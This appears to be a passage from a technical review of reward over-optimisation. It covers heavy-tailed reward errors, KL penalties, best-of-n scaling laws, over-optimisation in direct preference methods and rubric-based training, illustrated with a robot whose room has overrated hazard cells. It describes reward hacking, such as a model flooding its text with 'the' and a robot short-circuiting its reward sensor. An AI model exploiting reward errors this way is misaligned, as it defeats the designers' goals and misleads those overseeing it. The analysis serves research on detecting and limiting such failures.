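El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning for errors with thick tails. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That means keeping at least the top 48% or so when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. This is far too cautious for normally distributed errors, so anyone using the rule needs some idea of how thick the tail is, which is hard to estimate because extreme errors are rare in any sample.

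The results so far assume that errors are independent of true reward. That is hard to believe for a robot, since the same features that make a staircase dangerous also make it look different from the floor the network trained on. When errors depend on true reward, a stricter threshold can stop raising true reward without limit, even if the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is standard normal and the score is exactly right, except for states with a true reward between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, but very high scores come almost entirely from states in that range. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the states that pass it therefore approaches a finite limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it is 1, because the states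 nearest 1 need the least error to pass.

Dependence between the error and the goal can also make selection harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but a thicker tail where the goal is worse. As selection tightens, the average value of the goal falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. Both examples were constructed to prove that such outcomes are possible, but they give designers a reason to check whether the worst states are also the ones where the score could be most wrong.

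### Does a KL penalty prevent it?

Many systems use a KL penalty instead of a cut-off. Perfect training would then multiply each outcome's probability under the reference policy by exp(U/λ) and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes training on human feedback as this kind of exponential tilting of the original distribution. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and normal, the tilt raises average true reward by Var(V)/λ and average error by Var(X)/λ. The gain is split between true reward and error in the same proportions as under a cut-off.

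The companion theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* show that the effect of optimisation here also depends on the tails of the reward distributions. If true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper bound, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens towards zero. If the reference policy's learned rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. When true reward is light-tailed, those policies may be no better than the reference policy.

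The error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ shows how this is possible. It exceeds a million with probability 1/10¹⁸. Suppose a new policy produces such errors once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 1,000,000/100,000 = 10 to its average learned reward. The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased, 0.00001 × ln(10¹³), or only about 0.0003 nats.

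The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely raise the reward and the divergence together. They did produce the effect deliberately in a small language model, using a reward model's score as the true reward and adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training method adjusted its KL penalty to aim for a fixed divergence. The model first wrote readable text with too many uses of "the", then filled its responses with the word while the learned reward passed a billion. They acknowledge that limiting the size of rewards would have prevented this.

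Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have such tails. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for the chat model's text. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random sequences was ambiguous.

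They also searched for inputs that the larger model greatly overrated. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase divergence by about 13 nats and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. This makes it a very poor way to raise the reward while keeping divergence low.

This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models, although it concerns the learned reward and not its error, which nobody could observe. The search also covered a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. If the errors are light-tailed, the falls that Gao and colleagues measured need another cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the response's true quality are dependent, meaning that features that the reward model overrates may also make a response worse. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the policy's drift beyond the reward model's training data, which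 they call extremal Goodhart. The two explanations are compatible, and in both it matters where the errors occur.

### A room with 100 overrated cells

A constructed example shows how the location of the errors changes the effect of a cut-off. The robot's room has 10,000 cells. In 100 of them, around the stairs and the glass table, the robot would do damage, so their true reward is 0. The learned reward scores each of these hazard cells 0.95 and every other cell correctly. Of the correctly scored cells, 1,900 score at least 0.5, and the best 50 of these score between 0.90 and 0.94.

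At τ = 0.5, the high-reward region contains 2,000 cells, of which 100 (5%) are false inclusions, meaning hazards that the reward rates highly. Raising τ to 0.9 removes 1,850 good cells but no hazards, so false inclusions make up 67% of the remaining 150 cells.

Suppose instead that the learned reward gives the hazards 0.6. This is still a serious error, and the region at τ = 0.5 has the same makeup as before, but any cut-off above 0.6 now removes every hazard.

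| Score of the hazard cells | Cut-off τ | Cells in the region | False inclusions | Hazardous skills out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 150 | 67% | 13 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 50 | 0% | 0 |

The last column assumes that the agent learns 20 skills and spreads them evenly over the region. Raising the cut-off lowers the share of false inclusions only if it removes a larger proportion of the false inclusions than of the good cells. Designers can't check this from the scores, since a hazard with a score of 0.95 looks like an excellent cell.

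No score in this room exceeds 1, so the theorems about thresholds that rise without limit don't apply directly. But the outcome depends on a similar comparison, between the number of overrated states and the number of good states above the cut-off. The errors also depend strongly on true reward, since they are all in the worst cells, which is why strict selection does worse than no selection. A cell chosen at random from the strict region has a 67% chance of being a hazard, compared with 1% for a cell chosen from the whole room.

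Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give a general bound for this situation. They consider an agent that visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a chosen threshold, and stays there. If at most q states have a wrong reward and N states pass, the chance of picking a wrong one is at most q/N. The agent's expected true reward is therefore at least

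τ × (1 − q/N)

In the room with hazards at 0.95, this guarantees 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48, at the lower cut-off, but only 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.30, at the higher one.

Everitt and colleagues also derive the threshold with the best guarantee, 1 − √(q/S), where S is the total number of states. With 100 wrong cells in 10,000, the formula gives 0.9, the cut-off that does so badly here. It relies on at least 10% of all states having a true reward of 0.9 or more. In the example that would be 1,000 cells, and at most 10% of the region would then be false inclusions, but only 50 cells have a true reward that high. With the same number of errors, a strict cut-off can therefore be sensible when excellent states are common and dangerous when they are rare.

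### What the diversity term changes

An agent that only maximised the learned reward would end up in a hazard at either cut-off, because 0.95 is the highest score in the room. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can lose nearly all the available true reward even when its reward is wrong in only two states and the others offer plenty of good alternatives. In their example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it give the maximum reading, so the robot has no reason to leave.

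The diversity term spreads the agent across the region, so the agent's exposure to hazards depends on the share of false inclusions there. At τ = 0.5, this is a big improvement, since about 19 of the 20 skills go to good cells. At τ = 0.9, about seven do. But spreading out can also add risk. If a single safe cell scored 0.96, the pure maximiser would go there and avoid every hazard, while a diverse agent would still send about 13 skills into hazards at τ = 0.9.

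Diversity also makes it likely that at least one skill will lead to a hazard. If each of the 20 skills went to a random cell in the region at τ = 0.5, the chance of this would be 64%, and with 100 skills it would be over 99%. This risk is tolerable if someone inspects the skills and discards the bad ones, or if a bad skill merely wastes time, but much less so if one trip down the stairs destroys the robot.

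The benefit depends on spreading over states, which random actions don't necessarily achieve. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with one good state, which a single action reaches, and one overrated state, which all the other actions reach. When there are many actions, an agent that adds randomness to its actions still spends nearly all its time in the overrated state, while an agent that chooses evenly between the two states spends half its time there. Skills can have the same problem if they follow different routes but collect most of their reward from the same overrated state.

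An even spread is also only a baseline for CDP, because its encoder–decoder divides the region by features. The hazards may get more codes than their share of cells would suggest if they look very different from the rest of the region, or fewer if they all look alike.

### Where the overrated states come from

Ordinary gaps in the preference labels can produce errors like the hazards scored at 0.95. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyse preference datasets that contain very few comparisons of some choices. They use "reward hacking" to mean optimising a flawed learned reward in a way that leads to poor true performance, and they distinguish two types. In Type I, a poor choice looks good by chance, while in Type II a good choice looks bad. When a reward cut-off defines the region, the corresponding mistakes are false inclusion of poor states and false exclusion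 of good ones.

A single label can give a choice both a high rating and the error in that rating. Suppose choice A is better than choice C by one point of true reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person still prefers C about 27% of the time. If C appears in only one comparison, that is also the chance that all the evidence about it is wrong. With five comparisons, the chance that C wins most of them is about 12%, and with 25 it is under 1%. More labels on A don't reduce the uncertainty about C.

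Keeping only highly rated cells then favours poor cells that won their comparisons by luck. If 370 poor cells each appeared in one comparison against a cell one point better, about 100 would win. A reward fitted to those labels would tend to rate the winners too highly and the 270 losers about right or too low. The cut-off would discard most of the losers and keep many of the winners, so the errors inside the region would lean much more towards overestimates than the errors in the data.

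Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can happen with several common methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward network, including direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the Type I result, there are three possible choices with true rewards between 0 and 1. Even though over half the data covers the best choice, in some cases the trained policy has at least about a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best policy available. One misleading comparison of a poor choice is enough to cause this. Several of these methods are designed to keep the trained policy close to the initial one, but that doesn't prevent the failure.

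In the Type II result, the initial policy is already the best available, but the data barely covers its preferred choice, and the few labels go against that choice by chance. Training then makes the policy worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least about 10%. For our robot, this would be like the safe passage behind the table losing its only comparison and dropping below τ.

These are worst-case constructions with three options, so we can infer little from the 10% about how often real systems fail. A robot's reward network also generalises between similar states, which changes the pattern of errors. This can correct an unlucky label when the neighbouring states have plenty of good ones, but when the whole neighbourhood is poorly covered, one lucky clip at the top of the stairs can raise the score of the entire staircase.

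## How does true performance change as optimisation against the learned reward grows?

In theory, true reward can keep rising, level off or fall as selection gets stricter, depending on errors in the learned reward that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have therefore measured what happens, mostly in language models, using a stronger model in place of the true reward. They usually find that true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising.

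### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues worked with models from the GPT-3 series. They always marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

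One sample question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it selected one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The starting policy averages 0 on both scales, so the tornado answer's gold score was below average. From 30,000 answers, it selected one about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it rated the pothole above the sponge. Scores for a single question vary erratically, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

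### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later proved that the formula is only an upper limit. If a policy has two equally likely answers and one always scores higher, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each possible response is very unlikely, which is a reasonable assumption for long texts but not for an agent with few options.

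Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the decline takes over.

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The score returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The score returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

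Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain in gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats) and falls back to zero at 16 nats. Halving β moves the peak to 16 nats and doubles its height. A modest improvement in the proxy's robustness can therefore allow much more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many hump-shaped curves. Gao and colleagues are less satisfied with the reinforcement learning formula, which has an infinite slope at d = 0 and so must be wrong for very small changes.

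### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, which declined more slowly. With the policy and the data held fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so proxy size mainly affected how much the gold score fell under strong optimisation.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Labelling new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Guessing would give a test loss of 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons.

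Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation. Both policies peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger one might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) indicates that this is thin evidence for a general rule. It notes that the comparison covered only two sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones.

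Adding a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but didn't change the gold score at any given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty can't raise the peak gold score, though it can help a designer stop near it.

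Divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and its gold score began to fall at a larger divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward. Our robot could learn to wiggle before every turn, which would move it far from its starting policy without exploiting any error in the learned reward.

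### Does true reward always rise and then fall?

True reward doesn't always rise and then fall when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Because this preserves the ranking, best-of-n sampling can't make the true reward fall, even though every score is wrong.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, under best-of-n, true reward must either rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n grows. This would let a designer search for a single best n.

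The theorem as stated is too broad because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose that the top 10% of responses by learned reward are good, except for those between the top 0.1% and the top 0.001%, and that all the rest are useless. Best-of-n then returns a good response about 10% of the time at n = 1, 95% at n = 50, 10% at n = 10,000 and almost always at n = 1,000,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold if average true reward changes direction at most once as learned reward increases. That may often be the case, but a fall in true reward does not show that it will keep falling, and an early rise may not last.

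### The same hump without a separate reward model

Direct methods such as DPO have no separate reward network to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether over-optimisation still occurs. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons, three direct methods and seven values of the KL coefficient λ. In place of the gold score, they used each model's win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

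With all three methods, relaxing the limit on divergence first raised the win rate and then lowered it. Models with a looser limit often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these results support the rise and fall in win rate more than they support the exact formula.

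Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model, which began to decline almost immediately. With one of the methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO), the largest model showed little or no decline. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, because in a direct method the policy also acts as the reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is

λ × ln(policy's probability / reference policy's probability)

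A larger model may therefore do better for the same reason that a larger proxy does.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a policy can give response A, B or C, and the reference policy gives A and B equally often. The data contains two comparisons of A with B, and each response won once. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that gives A and B 50% of the time each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even though C appears in no comparison. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

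With DPO and another method, SLiC, a model's accuracy in predicting preferences had little or no relationship to its win rate, so checking accuracy gave little warning of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss are equally robust to optimisation, so test loss may be more informative for separate reward models. Correcting for response length, which these methods often exploit, didn't remove the hump.

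### How much gain can the labels support?

None of these experiments gave a formula for how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the policy may reach, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

When the budget is small, the policy can't move far enough to use all the information in the labels. Increasing the budget helps only until the policy has used all of that information.

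To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the number by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses, and they recorded the highest average gold score achieved at any n. They also tested exponential tilting, the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

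Peak gain rose roughly linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of labels, so each doubling of the labels added less than the one before. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain (R²) with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, a straight line in M explained only 57% of the variation, and one in √M explained 80%.

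The square root is less certain, because a straight line in ln M fitted almost as well. For the smallest proxy, the line reached 99.0%, against 99.2% for √(ln M), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root. With clean labels, the square root fitted better for the two larger proxies. Each fit used only ten values of M, and over that range √(ln M) is close to a straight line in ln M, so the data barely distinguish the two forms.

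### Why the gain has a ceiling

The theory behind the law treats optimisation as choosing from a list. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is available with probability p. The reference policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, while the optimised policy can use the M comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain is at most

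σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The bound combines two separate limits. The first comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity can differ between two distributions with a given divergence. Applied to t times the reward, for any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

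The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM are available on average. The labels give no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the available compared response with the highest reward. The highest of N independent normal values exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. Here N = 1 + 2pM, where the 1 allows for prompts where no compared response is worth choosing.

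Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this ceiling, using each response's expected true reward given the labels as the proxy. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers expected true reward, so a budget beyond the ceiling is wasted but harmless. The theorem therefore limits the gain but doesn't explain why true reward falls. A decline requires a proxy worse than the best possible estimate from the labels, as a neural network can be when it extrapolates.

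### From a KL budget to a cut-off

We can restate these results in terms of a cut-off on the learned reward. Suppose an agent keeps only the top share q of a reference distribution and otherwise behaves as before. Every outcome it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, so the logarithm of the probability ratio is ln(1/q) for each one, and the KL divergence is also ln(1/q). Keeping the better of two equally likely answers gives a KL divergence of ln 2, the limit in Beirami and colleagues' example. The divergence is 4.6 nats when the agent keeps the top 1% and 6.9 nats when it keeps the top 0.1%.

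By the best-of-n formula, these divergences equal those from choosing the best of about 270 and 2,700 samples. Both are well within the range that Gao and colleagues tested, so even a fairly ordinary cut-off can apply a lot of selection.

This is the minimum divergence needed to stay inside the region. If ten skills divide the region equally, each covers a tenth of it, and each skill's divergence rises by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. This increase comes from specialisation, not from stricter selection on the learned reward, so it shouldn't count as optimisation pressure in the same way.

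We can then use the penalty from the cut-off as K and compare it with the data term, ln(1 + 2pM). Hussonnois and colleagues labelled 1,400 comparisons themselves to check HaSD, although they did not limit the number of simulated labels in most of their experiments. The table shows both 1,400 comparisons and a much smaller set of 40. Here p is the fraction of labelled states that are options for the agent in each situation, so all of them are options when p is 1 and only a tenth are when p is 0.1.

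| Comparisons M | Availability p | Data term | Cut-off with the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 4.4 nats | top 1.2% |
| 40 | 0.1 | 2.2 nats | top 11% |
| 1,400 | 1 | 7.9 nats | top 0.036% |
| 1,400 | 0.1 | 5.6 nats | top 0.36% |

In this model, a cut-off stricter than the one in the last column can't raise the ceiling on true reward. With 40 comparisons and p = 1, for instance, a top-1% cut-off already goes slightly beyond what the labels can support.

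The table is illustrative and optimistic about how much the agent can learn from the labels. Its ceiling assumes the agent can identify the best of up to 2M states, even though each may have appeared in only one comparison. If every pair must be compared, 40 comparisons can rank only 9 states, and 1,400 can rank 53. The best of 9 is roughly the top 11%, and the best of 53 is roughly the top 2%.

### Where the conversion could fail

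The rewards may not be independent or normally distributed. Neighbouring places in a room usually have similar rewards, and Aouad and colleagues found that gold scores were skewed towards low values on all four test prompts they examined. Their law still fitted, so mild departures from these assumptions may not matter much. Heavy tails would matter more because they break the link between divergence and reward, as Kwa and colleagues proved for the learned reward.

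The conversion also requires a fixed reference distribution, but CDP applies its cut-off to a growing store of visited states. Suppose 1% of the stored states pass at first, which corresponds to 4.6 nats. Once the robot has spent enough time in the region that half of the stored states pass, the same cut-off is only 0.7 nats relative to the store. The figure falls only because the baseline has changed, and the robot is no closer to its original behaviour. The theorem also requires the pairs to be independent of the rewards, but CDP chooses new clips for labelling from an increasingly selected set of states.

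Finally, in the model, a comparison gives information only about the options compared. Real reward networks generalise, and Aouad and colleagues' experiment depended on this, since none of the test prompts appeared in the training data. Generalisation can make a few labels much more useful than the table suggests, but it can also produce confident errors about regions that nobody has labelled.

In the room with 100 overrated hazard cells, if the reference distribution covers all 10,000 cells evenly, the region at τ = 0.5 contains 20% of the cells and has a KL divergence from the reference of 1.6 nats. At τ = 0.9 it contains 1.5% of the cells and the divergence is 4.2 nats. Both cut-offs look acceptable because the data term is 7.9 nats with 1,400 comparisons and p = 1. But raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the proportion of the region's cells that are hazards from 5% to 67%, because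 the hazards are among the cells with the highest scores.

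## Does it matter whether the errors lie among the highest-rated cases?

In the room with 100 overrated cells, the learned reward scored 99% of the cells correctly, but the result of a strict cut-off depended on where the other 1% fell in the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much errors at each rank matter when training uses a KL penalty, and concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-rated cases. This is true of strong optimisation, but some of those errors may not affect an agent confined to a high-reward region.

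### How optimisation weights each rank

In the theorem, a response's true reward is its rank among the reference policy's responses, with ranks spread evenly from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A response with a true rank of 0.8 beats 80% of them, so a policy's average true rank is also its win rate against the reference policy. The learned reward uses the same values but may assign them to the wrong responses.

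Because ideal training with a KL penalty tilts the policy by exp(learned reward/λ), a response's weight grows exponentially with its learned rank u. The result is

average true rank = ∫ t(u) e^(u/λ) du / ∫ e^(u/λ) du

where t(u) is the true rank of the response at learned rank u, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. Reordering the responses leaves the set of scores unchanged, so the KL divergence depends only on λ. It is about 1.3 nats at λ = 0.1 and 3.6 nats at λ = 0.01.

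At λ = 0.1, the top tenth by learned rank carries 63% of the weight, the next tenth carries 23%, and the bottom half carries 0.7%. At λ = 0.01, the top hundredth carries 63%.

Best-of-n sampling gives similar weights. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shows that best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, applied to the logarithm of the rank. The best of 10 samples is in the top tenth 65% of the time, so λ = 0.1 is roughly as selective as best-of-10, and λ = 0.01 roughly as selective as best-of-100.

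### Wrong order and wrong membership

The formula gives the loss caused by any particular error, and the table compares three errors. The last column is for an agent that explores evenly among only the top tenth of cases by learned reward.

| Error in the learned reward | Average true rank, λ = 0.1 | Average true rank, λ = 0.01 | Average true rank, top-tenth cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
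| Order reversed within the top tenth | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Order reversed below the top tenth | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Worst 1% placed at the very top | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

Reversing the order within the top tenth lowers the average only slightly at λ = 0.1. The drop is larger at λ = 0.01, because nearly all the weight is on responses that the learned reward wrongly ranks at the very top. The average can't fall below 0.90 however strong the optimisation, because these responses all belong in the top tenth.

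The third row qualifies the paper's conclusion. At λ = 0.1, reversing the order below the top tenth causes a loss of 0.26, far more than reversing it within the top tenth. The lower ranks still have 37% of the weight, and the reversal puts some of the worst responses just below the top tenth. The loss disappears at λ = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that ranking only the top 10% correctly is nearly enough once the policy has moved a moderate distance.

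The error in the last row resembles the hazards in the robot's room. This error is harmful in every column, and by far the most harmful under strong optimisation.

A learned reward can make two kinds of error around the cut-off that defines the high-reward region. An ordering error misranks states on the same side of the cut-off, while a membership error puts a state on the wrong side, including or excluding it by mistake. A membership error does harm whether the learned reward only sets the boundary or also rewards the agent. An ordering error inside the region is harmless if the learned reward only sets the boundary, because the agent treats all the states there alike. If it also rewards the agent, the error draws the agent towards the worse states in the region.

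CDP uses the score in both ways, at different stages. It rewards the agent with the learned score during exploration, but not while the agent learns its final skills. Even during exploration, if the diversity term were removed, the learned reward would only have the effect of λ = 1. In a region with scores from 0.8 to 1, the top-rated state would then get only e^0.2, or about 1.2, times as many visits as the lowest-rated one. Ordering errors should therefore matter little in CDP compared with membership errors. SMERL is more exposed to ordering errors when its reward is learned, because it sets its return threshold using a policy trained only to maximise that reward.

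Moving the cut-off can turn one kind of error into the other. Suppose the learned reward reverses the order of the states within the top tenth. If a designer tightens the cut-off to the top twentieth, it keeps the states with true ranks from 0.90 to 0.95 and excludes the best 5%.

The theorem has two limitations. It uses ranks, which don't show how large a loss is, so falling downstairs counts as only slightly worse than spinning on the spot if the two are adjacent in the ranking. It also assumes that the learned reward is a function of the true reward, so two equally good responses must get the same score. This excludes errors like the bonus for apologies, which raised some responses above others of the same quality. The formula still works for such errors if t(u) is defined as the average true rank of all responses at learned rank u.

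### Errors that matter before training reaches its optimum

In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum, and errors lower in the ranking can then matter more. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts a policy towards responses that score above its current average. Each response's influence on the update is proportional to both its probability and its advantage over that average. A common, mediocre response can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one.

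In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre response started out more likely than the best one, the policy settled on it and made little progress for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response −1 helped, because the policy then moved directly to the best one. Overrating a bad but common response can cause the same delay, even if its score stays below the best response's.

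Shang and colleagues prove that errors on very unlikely responses have little effect for a limited period of training. Errors on responses that score below the policy's starting average are also usually harmless. These errors resemble ordering errors among states below a cut-off, which can't change which states enter the high-reward region.

They also tested whether these distinctions help predict training results by training four language models against 13 reward models each, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair, but their adjusted measure ignores those in which the worse response scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Knowing where the errors lie therefore helps,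 but leaves most of the variation between reward models unexplained.

The analysis assumes a single prompt and a simple policy, so it applies only loosely to a robot. A robot also has to reach a state before it can learn from the score there, and a diversity term pushes it to leave mediocre states.

### Training with sharper scores at the top

Zhang and colleagues tested their idea by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter base language model, with rubrics in place of a reward network. A rubric lists weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against them.

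To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two candidate responses and added or changed criteria to tell them apart. In a medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric also had a criterion for an urgent scan, which only one answer had mentioned, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The "good" candidates came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. When the researchers used several pairs, each round compared the two candidates that scored highest under the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then judged how often the trained model's response was better than the one from Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model.

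| Rubric | General prompts, filtered | General prompts, LMArena | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on 4 great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

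One great pair beat one good pair in every column, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. With 1,000 test prompts, a win rate in this range has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gaps could be chance. The gain from using four great pairs instead of one is larger in health and finance. But the researchers didn't test four good pairs, so part of that gain may come from extra refinement of any kind.

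They also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences, counting ties as wrong. Among pairs of strong responses, agreement rose from 40.3% with the original rubrics to 42.2% with one good pair, 45.8% with one great pair and 49.2% with four great pairs. Among weaker responses, the good pair helped slightly more than the great one. This supports the claim that better examples mainly help rubrics distinguish between strong responses. However, agreement on strong responses didn't fully track win rates, since the diverse pairs gave the best win rates but slightly lower agreement (47.9%) than the four great pairs.

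When training ran for longer, models trained with the original rubrics or one-pair refinements peaked early and then declined rapidly. The model trained with refinements from great, diverse pairs also declined, but much later. Better accuracy among the highest-rated cases delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners. Zhang and colleagues chose this to avoid disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge, but it means any blind spot of GPT-4.1 affects both the training and the test. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, is a partial check. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the great, diverse pairs.

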